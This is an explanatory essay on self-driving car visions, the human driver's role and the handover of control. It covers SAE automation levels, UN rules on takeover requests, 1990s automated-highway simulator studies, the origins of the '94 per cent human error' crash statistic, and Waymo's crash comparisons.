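# How visions of self-driving cars define the human driver's role and the handover of control

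## What the visions are and what handover means

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of a human driver's work. Carmakers, technology firms and governments have promised such cars for decades, and each promise implies a role for people. Depending on the plan, they may be passengers, supervisors, reserve drivers or remote helpers. If a human still does part of the driving, control has to pass between person and machine at some point, and this transfer, in either direction, is called the handover.

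A car is travelling on a motorway at 100 km/h. Software is steering and keeping a safe distance from the traffic ahead while the person behind the wheel reads. The sensors detect cones and a closed lane, part of roadworks that the software cannot handle. A symbol flashes on the instrument panel, a chime sounds, and the person has to look up, work out what is happening and drive. If they do nothing, the car will switch on its hazard lights after some seconds and stop.

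### The vision

The scene combines engineering with a picture of a better life, in which commuters have time to read. Scholars of science and technology call such a shared picture a sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term in 2009 to describe how nations tie science and technology to an idea of themselves. *Shaping the future*, by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, traces how Jasanoff widened it in 2015 to include companies, social movements and professional bodies. Jasanoff defined imaginaries that year as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". They rest on shared ideas of how people should live together, and on the belief that science and technology can bring that life about.

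"Collectively held" means, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, that a vision counts only once other people adopt it and start working to make it real. "Institutionally stabilized" means that organisations with money and authority sustain the vision through research programmes, consultations and rules. "Publicly performed" means that someone stages the imagined future where others can see it.

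Braun and Randell (2020), in *Futuramas of the present*, apply these ideas to self-driving cars. They find that the vision has institutional backing from carmakers, suppliers such as Bosch, technology firms such as Google and Intel, the US Department of Transportation and the European Commission. They also find it performed at motor shows. At Frankfurt in 2019, Mercedes-Benz presented autonomous vehicles amid moving escalators, lights and sound, in a setting that reminded them of Disneyland. Their title recalls Futurama, an exhibit in the General Motors pavilion at the New York World's Fair of 1939–40, and they regard today's vision as the latest in a long series. This is good evidence of backing and display, but weaker evidence that the wider public shares the vision, since most of it comes from the vision's promoters.

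Unlike a forecast, which estimates what will happen, an imaginary also contains a judgement about what ought to happen, and it can influence budgets and laws for years without coming true. Advertisements help to perform an imaginary but are distinct from it. Hendriks and colleagues similarly distinguish imaginaries from strategic expectations, which are claims about a particular technology that firms use to attract attention and investment. In their example from Germany, trade associations explained to member companies what they needed Industry 4.0 for, while the broader imaginary concerned the country's industrial future. In the same way, a carmaker's launch date for a motorway system is an expectation, while the idea that a decent society would free its members from driving is closer to an imaginary and persists even when many launch dates are missed.

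### The handover, second by second

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard better known as J3016. The driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what appears on it. It does not include choosing the destination. In the motorway car, the software performs the whole driving task, but only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions engineers designed it for.

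For cars that keep their lane by themselves, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) limits the operating domain to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The top speed is 130 km/h. The limits of an operating domain are often less clear than this. SAE International gives the example of a system that needs visible lane markings but can use a digital map or the vehicle in front where the markings have faded for a short stretch. It alerts the human only if the markings stay missing.

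That alert is the takeover request, or "transition demand" in the United Nations regulation. Under the regulation, roadworks are an unplanned event, meaning one that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen, and the car must issue the request as soon as its sensors detect them. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before the exit if nobody responds.

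The request to take over begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. If the person was reading on one of the car's own screens, the text disappears at once, but the car can't do this with a printed book. The warning must escalate within four seconds and by then include a signal the person can feel. Meanwhile the car keeps driving, perhaps more slowly. One way to complete the handover is to take hold of the steering wheel while cabin sensors confirm that the person is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors.

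The time budget is the number of seconds between the request and the moment when the human must be in control. Here it is normally at least ten, because the car may not start its minimal risk manoeuvre any earlier unless something has failed badly. In this manoeuvre, which the car performs by itself if nobody takes over, it switches on the hazard lights, slows down and stops, on the hard shoulder if it can get there safely and otherwise in its own lane. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds, and braking at 4 m/s², the normal maximum for the manoeuvre, takes another 160 or so. The cones may well be closer than that when the sensors detect them, so the system has a separate duty to stop before a lane blockage, whatever the human does. The ten seconds come from a rule. Researchers use experiments to measure how long people need, which they call takeover time.

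SAE International calls the person with the book a fallback-ready user, meaning someone who is able to drive and need not watch the road, but must respond to a takeover request or to an obvious fault such as a burst tyre. The standard distinguishes this receptivity from monitoring, just as people can notice a fire alarm without watching it. The United Nations regulation requires driver monitoring, in which the system must detect at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last thirty seconds. Otherwise, it warns the person and, within fifteen seconds, issues a takeover request. These checks allow reading but not sleeping, though national traffic law may still forbid reading at the wheel.

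### The six levels

SAE International sorts automation into six levels, according to how much of the driving task the system performs and who steps in when it can't go on. Critics have disputed the scale, which dates from 2014, but regulators and manufacturers use it everywhere. The human's duties are these:

- Level 0, no automation: the human does all the driving, even if the car gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency.
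- Level 1, driver assistance: the system either steers or controls speed; the human does the rest and supervises.
- Level 2, partial automation: the system steers and controls speed; the human watches the road, supervises and takes over immediately when necessary.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system performs the whole driving task in its operating domain; the human may look away but must respond to a takeover request or an evident fault.
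- Level 4, high automation: the system drives and also copes with its own failures in its operating domain; the human is a passenger with no duty to take over.
- Level 5, full automation: the system does the same wherever a human driver could manage; the human is again a passenger.

The motorway car belongs at Level 3, though it does more than that level requires. Under J3016, the human is responsible for bringing a Level 3 car to a safe stop and an automatic stop is optional, whereas the UN regulation requires one. At Level 2, a person reading in the driver's seat would be neglecting the driver's job, however smoothly the car drove.

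A "role" in this scheme is what the design expects of a person, rather than what the person does. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". The roles are technical, and SAE International says explicitly that they do not settle anything in law, so a court may take a different view.

### The ironies of automation

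Long before cars with automated driving were on sale, industrial psychology offered an explanation for why a competent driver would find it hard to take back the wheel. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in which automatic controls ran things in normal conditions and a human stood by for abnormal ones. Designers tended to see the operator as unreliable and to automate whatever they could. This left the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody had worked out how to automate, and designers gave little thought to supporting the operator in doing them.

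The human's remaining job is mostly to watch and step in, and automation makes people worse at both. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. The skill needed to step in also fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around its target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become inexperienced again, and takes over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

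The person taking over also lacks knowledge of the present state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver reading on the motorway has about ten seconds to take over. A motorway is simpler than a chemical works and one look through the windscreen reveals a good deal, so the two figures are not really comparable. But the difficulty is the same in kind, because anyone who has to act at once must rely on the little they have had time to take in.

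The takeover request relieves part of the vigilance problem. Bainbridge held that only an automatic alarm could catch rare abnormalities, and Level 3 supplies one, although she also wondered who would notice when the alarm itself stopped working. Level 2 leaves the monitoring to the human, so the problem remains in full. Neither level helps drivers maintain their skills. The paper's remedies are a short spell of manual control in every shift or practice in a simulator, but both assume an employer who can order them, and private motorists have none. Motorists who drive the ordinary roads at either end of the motorway do get regular practice that many plant operators lacked, but they will get less as the automated part of the journey grows. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.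 Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most investment in training their operators.

She also advised that if a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide that and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the machine. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, she said the machine should do it automatically. A car does not fit neatly into either case because, unlike an aircraft, it can stop, but stopping in a live motorway lane is hazardous.

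Self-driving cars deepen the irony because their computer vision depends on machine learning. The software learns from large sets of labelled images to estimate what the shapes in front of the cameras most probably are. The person in the driver's seat cannot see that estimate. They see a lorry, and discover that the software has misclassified it only when the car fails to brake. Bainbridge had already argued that an operator cannot check a faster computer's decisions in real time and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. She suggested that if closer checking was essential, the computer would have to work by methods and at a speed that a human could follow. Engineers can hardly do that with a statistical model of the road without giving up what makes it useful.

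Humans are still part of the system when the software is driving. Low-paid workers, many of them in poor countries, label the images used to train the software, and cameras in the cabin monitor the supervising driver for signs of inattention. When the car hits something, the person in the driver's seat can still be blamed, despite having had the least chance of knowing what the software was about to do. This is the most serious objection to the arrangement, but who is blamed depends on how legislators and courts assign responsibility, and countries have begun to do so in different ways.

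Four questions therefore apply to any vision of a self-driving car. What role do its promoters give the human? How does control pass between human and machine, with what signal and in how many seconds? What did people do in that role, compared with what the designers expected? Who is responsible for a crash?

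## The automated highway and the driver who must take over at the exit

The best-known early vision of the self-driving car is Futurama, the General Motors exhibit of 1939 and 1940. Visitors in moving chairs looked down on a model of the American landscape of 1960. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, most came out silent and mesmerised, with a button that read "I Have Seen the Future". *Driverless Dreams* (Stayton, 2015), a study of the stories people have told about automated cars, puts the attendance at 28,000 a day.

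On the model's expressways, curved barriers were to hold each car in its lane while radio control kept it at a distance from the next one. In *Magic Motorways*, the exhibit's designer, Norman Bel Geddes (1940), wrote that the cars and roads of 1960 would contain devices to correct the faults of human drivers. He thus treated the driver as a source of error, to be corrected by the road as much as by the car. He also proposed small cars for cities, suburban underground lines and park-and-ride sites. Reviewers mostly passed over these proposals and wrote about cars driving themselves across the country in 24 hours, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Job 384, Magic Motorways Book, 1938-1956*, a catalogue entry for the designer's papers.

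Visitors saw Futurama's traffic from above, so they learned little about what the former driver would do. A 1950s advertisement for America's Electric Light and Power Companies was more specific, showing a family in a car with a bubble canopy on an empty highway. Mother and daughter are playing dominoes, and the son is admiring a model jet. The father, in what would be the driver's seat, has turned his back to the wheel to watch. According to the text, electronic devices in the road will steer the car and set its speed, and traffic jams, collisions and driver fatigue will disappear.

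Other visions from the period gave people a role outside the car. General Motors' films for its Firebird concept cars put staff in control towers along the highway. At the company's second Futurama, in 1964, a tower operator was to drive every car in an automatic lane, controlling the steering, braking and speed.

All this is evidence of what promoters wanted people to look forward to, but it is little evidence of what engineers could do. The electricity companies had no car to sell, and the Firebird II had no automated functions. General Motors did build a car that followed a cable under the road surface, and in 1958 it ran along a one-mile test road without the driver's hands on the wheel. The road had a banked loop at each end, so the car could turn round without leaving the cable. None of the mid-century pictures that Stayton describes shows the moment when the guided road ends and the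 father has to turn round and drive.

Stayton argues that the press and many engineers came to treat complete autonomy as the only future worth discussing, although real systems have nearly always mixed human and automatic control. The earliest case in the study is a radio-controlled car that travelled down Broadway in 1925 with an operator in a second car behind it. The following year, newspapers described a similar vehicle as if it drove itself. The designers of the 1990s automated highway could not overlook the human driver, because their cars had to return to ordinary roads.

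### The programme of the 1990s

In 1991 the US Congress passed a transport act that provided for research into a fully automated highway and set 1997 as the deadline for a demonstration. A congressional report described the goal as "hands-off, feet-off" driving. Government, industry and universities worked on it through the National Automated Highway System Consortium. The Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors In The Automated Highway System* (1995) lists the expected benefits as fewer crashes, because drivers would have less chance to make mistakes, and more cars on the same road, because the system would control their speeds and the gaps between them.

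Engineers had not settled what the road would look like. The Federal Highway Administration's *Human Factors Design Of Automated Highway Systems* (1995) sets out seven scenarios. In the simplest, which was meant to be transitional, self-contained automated cars would drive on highways much like existing ones. At the other extreme, automated cars would have their own highway. Intermediate versions had a reserved lane, with or without barriers, in which cars travelled singly or in groups. In the versions that researchers tested with drivers, a motorist drove onto the motorway as usual, entered the reserved lane, gave control to the system, and took it back to leave. Engineers called the two procedures check-in and check-out.

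### Check-out

The most detailed plan for check-out came from the contractor Calspan, in the Federal Highway Administration's *Precursor Systems Analyses of Automated Highway Systems* (1995). Calspan's analysts worried that a driver who had not been controlling the car might be asleep or unprepared at the end of the automated trip. Before the system returned control, check-out therefore had to establish that the car's manual controls worked and that the driver was fit to use them.

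A full set of psychological tests would have taken too long, since most of them need at least five minutes and motorists would not put up with them at every exit. The analysts proposed instead to build the test into the act of taking control. In outline, a normal check-out would go like this:

1. Before an exit, the system asks whether the driver wants to leave the highway. Drivers need not have chosen a destination beforehand, and an answer also shows that they are awake.
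2. The system checks that the steering wheel and pedals still act on the wheels, brakes and throttle.
3. A signal announces that the car is ready to hand over. It appears in the driver's forward view, to draw the eyes to the road, and leaves enough time for even the slowest drivers to get a sense of the traffic.
4. The driver gives a response that requires understanding, such as pressing a button that corresponds to the correct speed or to a random number on a roadside sign. A voice can meanwhile describe any unusual road conditions.
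5. With hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, the driver makes a small steering movement, taps the brake and so takes control.

Calspan considered the last step the most important. The driver must take control, and the car must never simply give it up, or there could be a moment when nobody is driving. This test is more demanding than the one in today's United Nations rules for lane-keeping cars, which do not require drivers to show that they have understood anything.

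The car keeps moving during the test, so check-out has to begin well before the driver takes over. If *v* is the car's speed, *t* the length of one test and *n* the number of attempts allowed, it must begin at least *v* × *t* × *n* before the point where the driver must be in control. At 60 mph (97 km/h), the car travels a quarter of a mile, or about 400 metres, during a 15-second test, and a second attempt doubles that. At 95 mph, the highest speed in the later experiments, the car would travel nearly 1.3 kilometres during two attempts.

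Calspan expected some drivers to fail the first test and wanted to allow one or two retests, because a driver might have made a slip or failing might be enough to wake them up. If a driver failed every attempt, the system could carry them on to the next exit and use the time to rouse them. This might mean a long detour where exits were far apart, and cars already in a transition lane might have to merge back into the automated traffic. Alternatively, the system could park the car at the intended exit, which would require a breakdown lane or a car park where drivers could recover.

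Somebody would also have to set a pass mark high enough to stop drivers who could not handle the car from taking control, but not so high that it held back fit drivers. The analysts preferred to inconvenience some fit drivers, but left the threshold to future experiments. They did not intend the test to detect drunkenness, which they considered a police matter.

Unlike a planned exit, an emergency check-out would follow a malfunction mid-trip, usually with little warning. There would be time only for a minimal test and an alarm, so the designers might have to accept less certainty that the driver was fully engaged, even though the situation would be more dangerous.

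Calspan, a contractor for the Federal Highway Administration, assumed that drivers would have to stay awake and monitor the automation, at least in early systems, to be ready for such an emergency. The driver would be "promoted to the post of system monitor", a job for which Bainbridge had found people poorly suited in control rooms. Calspan's analysts cited research in which people's performance on monitoring tasks began to fall after only five minutes.

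Their remedy was to test drivers during the trip as well. The tests had to be meaningful, because people do badly on tasks they think are pointless. The question about each coming exit could serve as a test. If a driver repeatedly failed to answer, the system would park the car in the breakdown lane. In an emergency, such as a passenger having a heart attack, the driver could also press a panic button to stop the car at the roadside without a handover.

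Nobody had tested any of this on drivers. Calspan's analysts used engineering analysis, group brainstorming and a literature review, and concluded that they could not yet design a specific check-out process. They asked for experiments on how well people retake control at high speed and with short gaps between cars.

### Drivers in the Iowa simulator

Such experiments were already under way at the University of Iowa, where a Ford saloon stood on a moving platform inside a projection dome. Bloomfield, Buck and colleagues (1995) report the first two in *Human Factors Aspects of the Transfer of Control from the Automated Highway*. The first involved 36 drivers aged 25 to 34, and the second involved 24 drivers aged 65 or older.

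The researchers chose the layout that would need the least rebuilding of existing roads. Automated cars used the left lane of a three-lane motorway, and ordinary traffic used the other two, averaging 55 mph (89 km/h). No barrier separated the automated lane from the others, and there was no transition lane where a departing car could slow down.

Each trial began with the driver's car in the middle of a string of three. The system had full control of the car, with the steering wheel locked and the brake pedal having no effect. After two to four minutes, when the exit was 60 seconds away, the driver heard a tone and a spoken message. The driver could then take control by holding the wheel and pressing either pedal, and had to move into the centre lane, then the right lane, and leave the motorway. This handover was much simpler than Calspan's because it did not test the driver's fitness.

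The researchers varied three things besides age. The automated lane ran at 65, 80 or 95 mph (105, 129 or 153 km/h), and each driver experienced only one speed. The gap between cars in the string was 1 second, a quarter of a second or a sixteenth of a second. The shortest gap is less than two metres at the lowest speed. Traffic in the ordinary lanes was either light or twice as dense. Each person drove all six combinations of gap and density, for a total of 360 trials.

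These are the averages for both age groups together:

| Speed of automated lane | From exit message to taking control | Further time in automated lane | Speed on leaving the lane | Delay to the car behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 km/h | 13.4 s | 8.6 s | 92 km/h | 1.4 s |
| 129 km/h | 10.2 s | 11.1 s | 104 km/h | 2.6 s |
| 153 km/h | 10.9 s | 15.2 s | 110 km/h | 6.7 s |

Drivers had a full minute to respond and could choose their moment, so the response times in the second column do not measure how fast people can react. In later experiments with Level 3 cars, people often have only a few seconds. The more useful finding is that drivers responded faster with practice. Both groups took about 17 seconds on their first trial, but over the remaining five the younger drivers averaged 10.4 seconds and the older ones 9.0. A motorist who used an automated highway once a month might stay closer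 to 17 seconds.

Six trials ended in a collision. Bloomfield and colleagues set three aside as artefacts of the experiment. One followed a fault in the simulator's images. In another, the driver hit a car in a blind spot, probably because the simulator had no right-hand mirror. In the third, the driver missed the exit message, took control at once when the experimenter pointed this out, changed lanes at full speed and ran into the car ahead. This exclusion is harder to accept because, although the experimenter's prompt was artificial, a check-out procedure would have to cope with drivers who miss a message and then act in haste.

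The three collisions the researchers did count all happened in the 120 trials at 153 km/h, when drivers moved into the centre lane too fast for the gap available. One involved a younger driver and two involved older drivers. Drivers also made 14 lane incursions, in which a wheel touched or crossed the line but they did not complete the lane change. Younger drivers made six in 216 trials and older drivers eight in 144. The numbers are too small for a statistical comparison, but the researchers considered them unacceptably high for one or two minutes of manual driving per trial.

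The Federal Highway Administration notes in its summary that the same drivers had no collisions or incursions when they changed lanes in practice trials. The comparison is inexact, because in practice they started from ordinary motorway speeds in light traffic. Still, it makes poor general driving skill an unlikely explanation.

A better explanation may be that drivers had got used to the speed. Those who came from the fastest lane had slowed by more than 40 km/h before they moved over, yet they still entered the centre lane about 22 km/h faster than the traffic there. Bloomfield and colleagues considered whether the drivers were hurrying to catch the exit, but the drivers said they had had enough time. The researchers leaned towards a carry-over effect, in which a few minutes at high speed make a lower speed feel slower than it is. If that is right, a driver can be awake, attentive and willing,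 and pass a test of all three, but still misjudge their speed at the exit.

The handover also reduced the capacity that the highway was meant to increase. Each driver who slowed down in the automated lane would hold up the string of cars behind, so the strings would have to run further apart to let people out. The researchers calculated that, with gaps wide enough for this, the lane could carry about 2,090 vehicles an hour at 105 km/h but only 635 at 153 km/h.

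A different road layout could remove much of this difficulty. In most of the schemes then under discussion, the system would slow the car to the speed of ordinary traffic before the driver took over. These experiments did not test that case. They are strong evidence against the cheapest layout but weaker evidence against handing over at an exit in general.

Handing control to the system went better. In the third experiment of the series, *Human Factors Aspects of the Transfer of Control from the Driver*, 24 drivers steered into the automated lane and handed over control without a collision. All were between 25 and 34, so the result may not hold for older drivers. Here too, higher speeds required longer gaps between strings of cars, from 1.1 seconds at 105 km/h to 7.3 seconds at 153 km/h.

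### A handover on a bend

Drivers choose to leave at an exit, but a later Iowa experiment studied drivers who had to fill in because the system could no longer do its whole job. In the Federal Highway Administration's *The Driver's Response to an Automated Highway System with Reduced Capability* (1996), 60 drivers, half of them aged 65 or older, approached an 810-metre stretch where the system could not steer, could not control speed, or could do neither. Most of the stretch curved left. The cars were travelling at 129 or 153 km/h, and the warning came 20 seconds before the stretch began.

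Half the drivers could take over at any time after the warning. The others had to wait for a final command, given with a countdown about three seconds before automated control ended. Of the 30 who could take over early, 11 waited for the command at least once. Of these 11, the seven older drivers waited in 21 of their 28 trials and the four younger ones in 14 of 16. Everyone eventually took control, but a long warning evidently does not guarantee an early handover, since some people treat the final command as the signal to act.

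Drivers kept to the lane less accurately than the system did. Around the bend, the car drifted 16 centimetres to the left when the system steered and 66 centimetres to the right when the driver steered. When the driver also had to control the speed, the drift to the right grew to 77 centimetres, which left the car's right side on average only ten centimetres from the edge of the 3.7-metre lane. The researchers advised against the narrower lanes that planners had hoped would save space on automated highways. They recommended that the system encourage drivers to slow down and warn them that they might overshoot.

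Two features of the design limit the conclusions. No group drove the same bend by hand from the start, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drift came from the handover rather than from taking a bend at such speeds. Also, when drivers controlled their own speed, the simulated cars in front and behind matched it, keeping the gaps constant. On a real road, these gaps of two to eleven metres would have been the greatest danger, and the experiment could not show how drivers would manage them.

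### The end of the programme

The consortium met its deadline. In August 1997 it demonstrated automated cars on a motorway near San Diego, including a closely spaced group that followed magnets in the road surface. Soon afterwards, the Department of Transportation withdrew its support and turned to technology that carmakers could sell sooner, such as collision warnings. One problem was that a reserved lane is useless without many equipped cars, but few people will buy an equipped car before the lane exists. The goal had also been vague from the start. Stayton cites the journalist Matt Novak, who thinks the 1991 act's biggest fault was that it didn't define a fully automated highway system.

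The government's own reports had recorded most of the difficulties of the handover by the time the programme ended, though the handover was not what ended it. Besides the lapses of attention and the misjudged speeds, Federal Highway Administration contractor Calspan had drawn on aviation research to warn of mode confusion, in which a person does what would be right under manual control while the automated system is still driving, or the reverse. Calspan also warned that people overestimate how well they understand an automated system because they seldom meet a situation that exposes the gaps in their knowledge.

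Training could prepare drivers for an emergency, but it is expensive, and they might forget it by the time a rare emergency came. Calspan's analysts cited the view that the decision to train drivers might therefore depend less on cost than on who would be liable for a crash after a failed emergency check-out, but they did not say who should be liable.

They considered whether better automation would solve the problem. In a mature system, they thought, the car might handle every emergency and the driver might sleep until the exit. This would eliminate the emergency check-out but make the normal one harder, because the system would have to wake the driver and then test someone who knew nothing about the traffic outside. As long as the automation ended with the highway, improving it would leave the driver less prepared to take over at the exit.

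## The claim that drivers cause 94 per cent of crashes

The automated highway of the 1990s still needed a driver at the exit. Many later promoters of self-driving cars hoped to do without one, and they supported the idea with the statistic that human error causes 93 or 94 per cent of crashes. Braun and Randell found versions of it in government reports, textbooks and company publicity. Mercedes-Benz, for example, described the 90 per cent figure as "a fact" on its website in 2020. Some transport researchers inferred that computer-driven cars could in principle cut deaths and injuries by about the same percentage. The newer argument is for removing the driver altogether, as Google decided to do, rather than having the road and the car correct the driver's faults, as Geddes had wanted.

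### The Indiana study

The 93 per cent figure comes from a single county: Monroe County, Indiana, where a team at Indiana University investigated accidents between 1972 and 1977 for the US Department of Transportation. *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (Treat, Tumbas and colleagues, 1979) describes three levels of work. The first was collecting background data, such as police reports and licence records. At the second, technicians went straight to the scenes of 2,258 accidents. At the third, a group that included a psychologist and an automotive engineer examined 420 of these in depth, interviewing the drivers again and inspecting the cars in a garage.

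The investigators counted something as a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. They called a cause "certain" if they had no doubt, which they compared to a 95 per cent confidence level, and "probable" if their confidence was about 80 per cent. The technicians found a certain human cause in 64.3 per cent of accidents and the in-depth team in 70.7 per cent. When the in-depth team added probable causes, its figure rose to 92.6 per cent. People round up and quote this last figure, usually without the word "probable".

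On the same basis, the in-depth team found environmental causes, such as slick roads and blocked views, in 33.8 per cent of accidents and vehicle causes in 12.6 per cent. The three figures add up to 139 because one accident can have several causes. The overlaps look like this:

| Causes rated certain or probable | Share of in-depth accidents |
|---|---|
| Human only | 57.1% |
| Human and environmental | 26.4% |
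| Human and vehicle | 6.2% |
| Human, environmental and vehicle | 2.9% |
| Environmental only | 3.3% |
| Vehicle only | 2.4% |
| Environmental and vehicle | 1.2% |

The first four rows add up to the 92.6 per cent. In 38 per cent of the accidents with a human cause, the team also found something wrong with the road, the conditions or the vehicle. Drivers were the only cause found in 57.1 per cent of all accidents, still a majority but well below 92.6 per cent.

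The team left large trucks out of the sample, and until February 1974 it worked only ten hours a day, so it missed many night-time and drink-driving accidents. Some motorists refused to take part in the in-depth stage. In 2008 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told Congress that the results were seriously outdated and came from one small part of the country.

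### The critical reason

By then NHTSA had carried out its own survey, which *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) summarises. Between 2005 and 2007, investigators examined 5,470 crashes, which statisticians weighted to represent the whole country. According to NHTSA's manual for the data, each crash involved at least one light vehicle damaged badly enough to need towing, and investigators collected at least 600 items of information on each crash. They assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. Vehicle component failures and the environment each accounted for about 2 per cent.

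To find the critical reason, an investigator first identifies the critical pre-crash event, such as a car crossing into another's path. The critical reason is the immediate reason for that event, and often the last failure in a chain. Investigators assign only one to each crash, so these shares cannot overlap as the Indiana ones do. They record other contributing conditions separately, as associated factors.

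The last failure before a crash may follow several others, and it need not be the most important one or anyone's fault. If a driver misjudges a badly designed junction, that is an error in the survey's sense, but a court might blame the highway authority, or nobody. Newspapers easily miss this distinction. The column in the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) appeared under a headline that had the driver "at fault in 94% of crashes", although the column itself defines a critical reason. The margin of 2.2 points accounts for variation between samples of crashes, but not for the effect of coding them differently.

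### One crash, coded twice

In a hypothetical crash, a woman is driving home in the rain at the speed limit, on nearly bald tyres. An overgrown hedge hides the stop sign at a junction until she is close to it. She glances at the radio for a second, looks up, sees the sign and brakes. The car slides into the junction and hits a van.

The Indiana team would ask of each factor whether the crash would have happened without it. If the driver had been watching the road, she would have stopped in time, so inattention is a certain human cause. If someone had trimmed the hedge, she would probably have braked sooner, and on a dry road the car would probably have stopped, so the hedge and the wet road are environmental causes. If the engineer calculates that decent tyres would probably have stopped her a metre short of the van's path, the tyres are a probable vehicle cause. If decent tyres would only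 have reduced the speed of the impact, the team would record them as "severity-increasing" instead. With human, environmental and vehicle causes, the crash counts once under each of the three headings and belongs in the 2.9 per cent row of the table.

An investigator in the national survey would start from the moment the car entered the junction. The immediate reason for the crash was that the driver noticed the sign too late. This is a recognition error, the most common type of driver error in the survey at 41 per cent. The investigator can also record the hedge, the rain and the tyres as associated factors, but the crash counts only once in the published percentages, under "driver".

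Trimming the hedge or replacing the tyres might have prevented this crash, and so might a computer driver that the radio could not distract. The percentage of crashes with a human cause therefore cannot show which remedy would prevent the most crashes, or at what cost. Treat and colleagues themselves warned that the best countermeasure for a human error might be a change to the car or the road, and gave radar-operated brakes as a possible remedy for inattention. They also warned that, in hindsight, investigators tend to see an accident as more predictable and avoidable than it was, so removing a cause might not prevent every accident attributed to it.

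### Does the coding build in its answer?

Braun and Randell make one claim about statistics and another about automobility, the whole system of cars, drivers, roads, fuel, laws and habits. The statistical claim is that researchers find the driver at fault because of how they set up these studies. The researchers assign causes to the driver, the vehicle or the environment, and they count the vehicle only if it is defective. They do not count a car in perfect order as a cause, even if it is moving fast enough to kill. To show how odd this is, Braun and Randell restate the Indiana figure as a finding that vehicles were not a probable cause of 87.4 per cent of car accidents. They compare this reasoning with the argument that people, rather than guns, kill people. They write that one could just as well conclude that the combination of car, driver and road causes 100 per cent of crashes.

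The Indiana report supports them on an important point: the share of crashes attributed to drivers depends partly on how much one expects of the car. Treat and colleagues defined a cause as substandard performance, and admitted that their choice of standard was "somewhat arbitrary". They expected drivers to be alert, sober and defensive, but expected cars only to work as cars were built to at the time. They wrote that they would have listed many more vehicle causes if they had assumed that a normal car had anti-lock, radar-operated brakes.

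A good reply, however, is that a car is present in every car crash, so its presence cannot explain why one journey ended in a crash and thousands of similar ones did not. Neither explanation refutes the other, because the investigators wanted to explain that difference, while Braun and Randell want to know why a society has so many crashes at all. The car is an obvious part of the answer to their question.

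The three headings also don't determine the share of crashes attributed to each. The Indiana project grew out of an earlier study of vehicle defects, and its engineers tested brakes, tyres and steering in detail. They could have found that bad brakes caused a third of accidents, but they rated gross brake failure as at least a probable cause in 3.1 per cent. Braun and Randell acknowledge that nobody has studied how the coders worked, so they can show what the codebooks leave out, but not that the coders misjudged the crashes they coded.

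Their objection is stronger against the 94 per cent figure than against the 92.6 per cent figure, because the Indiana team could name as many causes as it found, while the national survey selects the immediate reason for the critical event. As long as a human is steering and braking, that reason will usually be something the human did or failed to do, even if better roads or slower cars could have prevented most of the crashes.

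### Crashes without a driver

Even if the 94 per cent is a poor guide to causes, removing drivers may still prevent crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tried to estimate the effect in 2020, when there was little driverless traffic to measure. Carrier Management (2020), an insurance trade publication, reports that IIHS researchers analysed more than 5,000 police-reported crashes and sorted the drivers' errors by type. They concluded that cars whose only advantages were seeing better than people and never becoming tired or otherwise incapacitated would avoid about a third of crashes. The other crashes involved mistakes that self-driving systems were not equipped to handle any better than people, such as misjudging what others will do or choosing to drive too fast for the conditions.

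This older estimate depends on how the cars drive. If a passenger could tell the car to hurry, its excellent sensors would not prevent the crashes that hurrying causes. IIHS researcher Mueller, quoted in Automotive Fleet, therefore urged designers "to prioritize safety over rider preferences". For instance, a car might go more slowly than a human driver would where there are many pedestrians.

Driverless taxis have since covered enough distance for direct comparisons with human drivers. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest peer-reviewed comparison and covers 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) with nobody in the driver's seat. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results as 85 per cent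 fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes.

Waymo has applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the differences, from which one can work out the approximate counts:

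| Worst outcome in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The intervals in the last column come from a simple Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of rare events. The calculation treats the human figure as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because there were only three such crashes. Even the lower end of that interval is a large reduction, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

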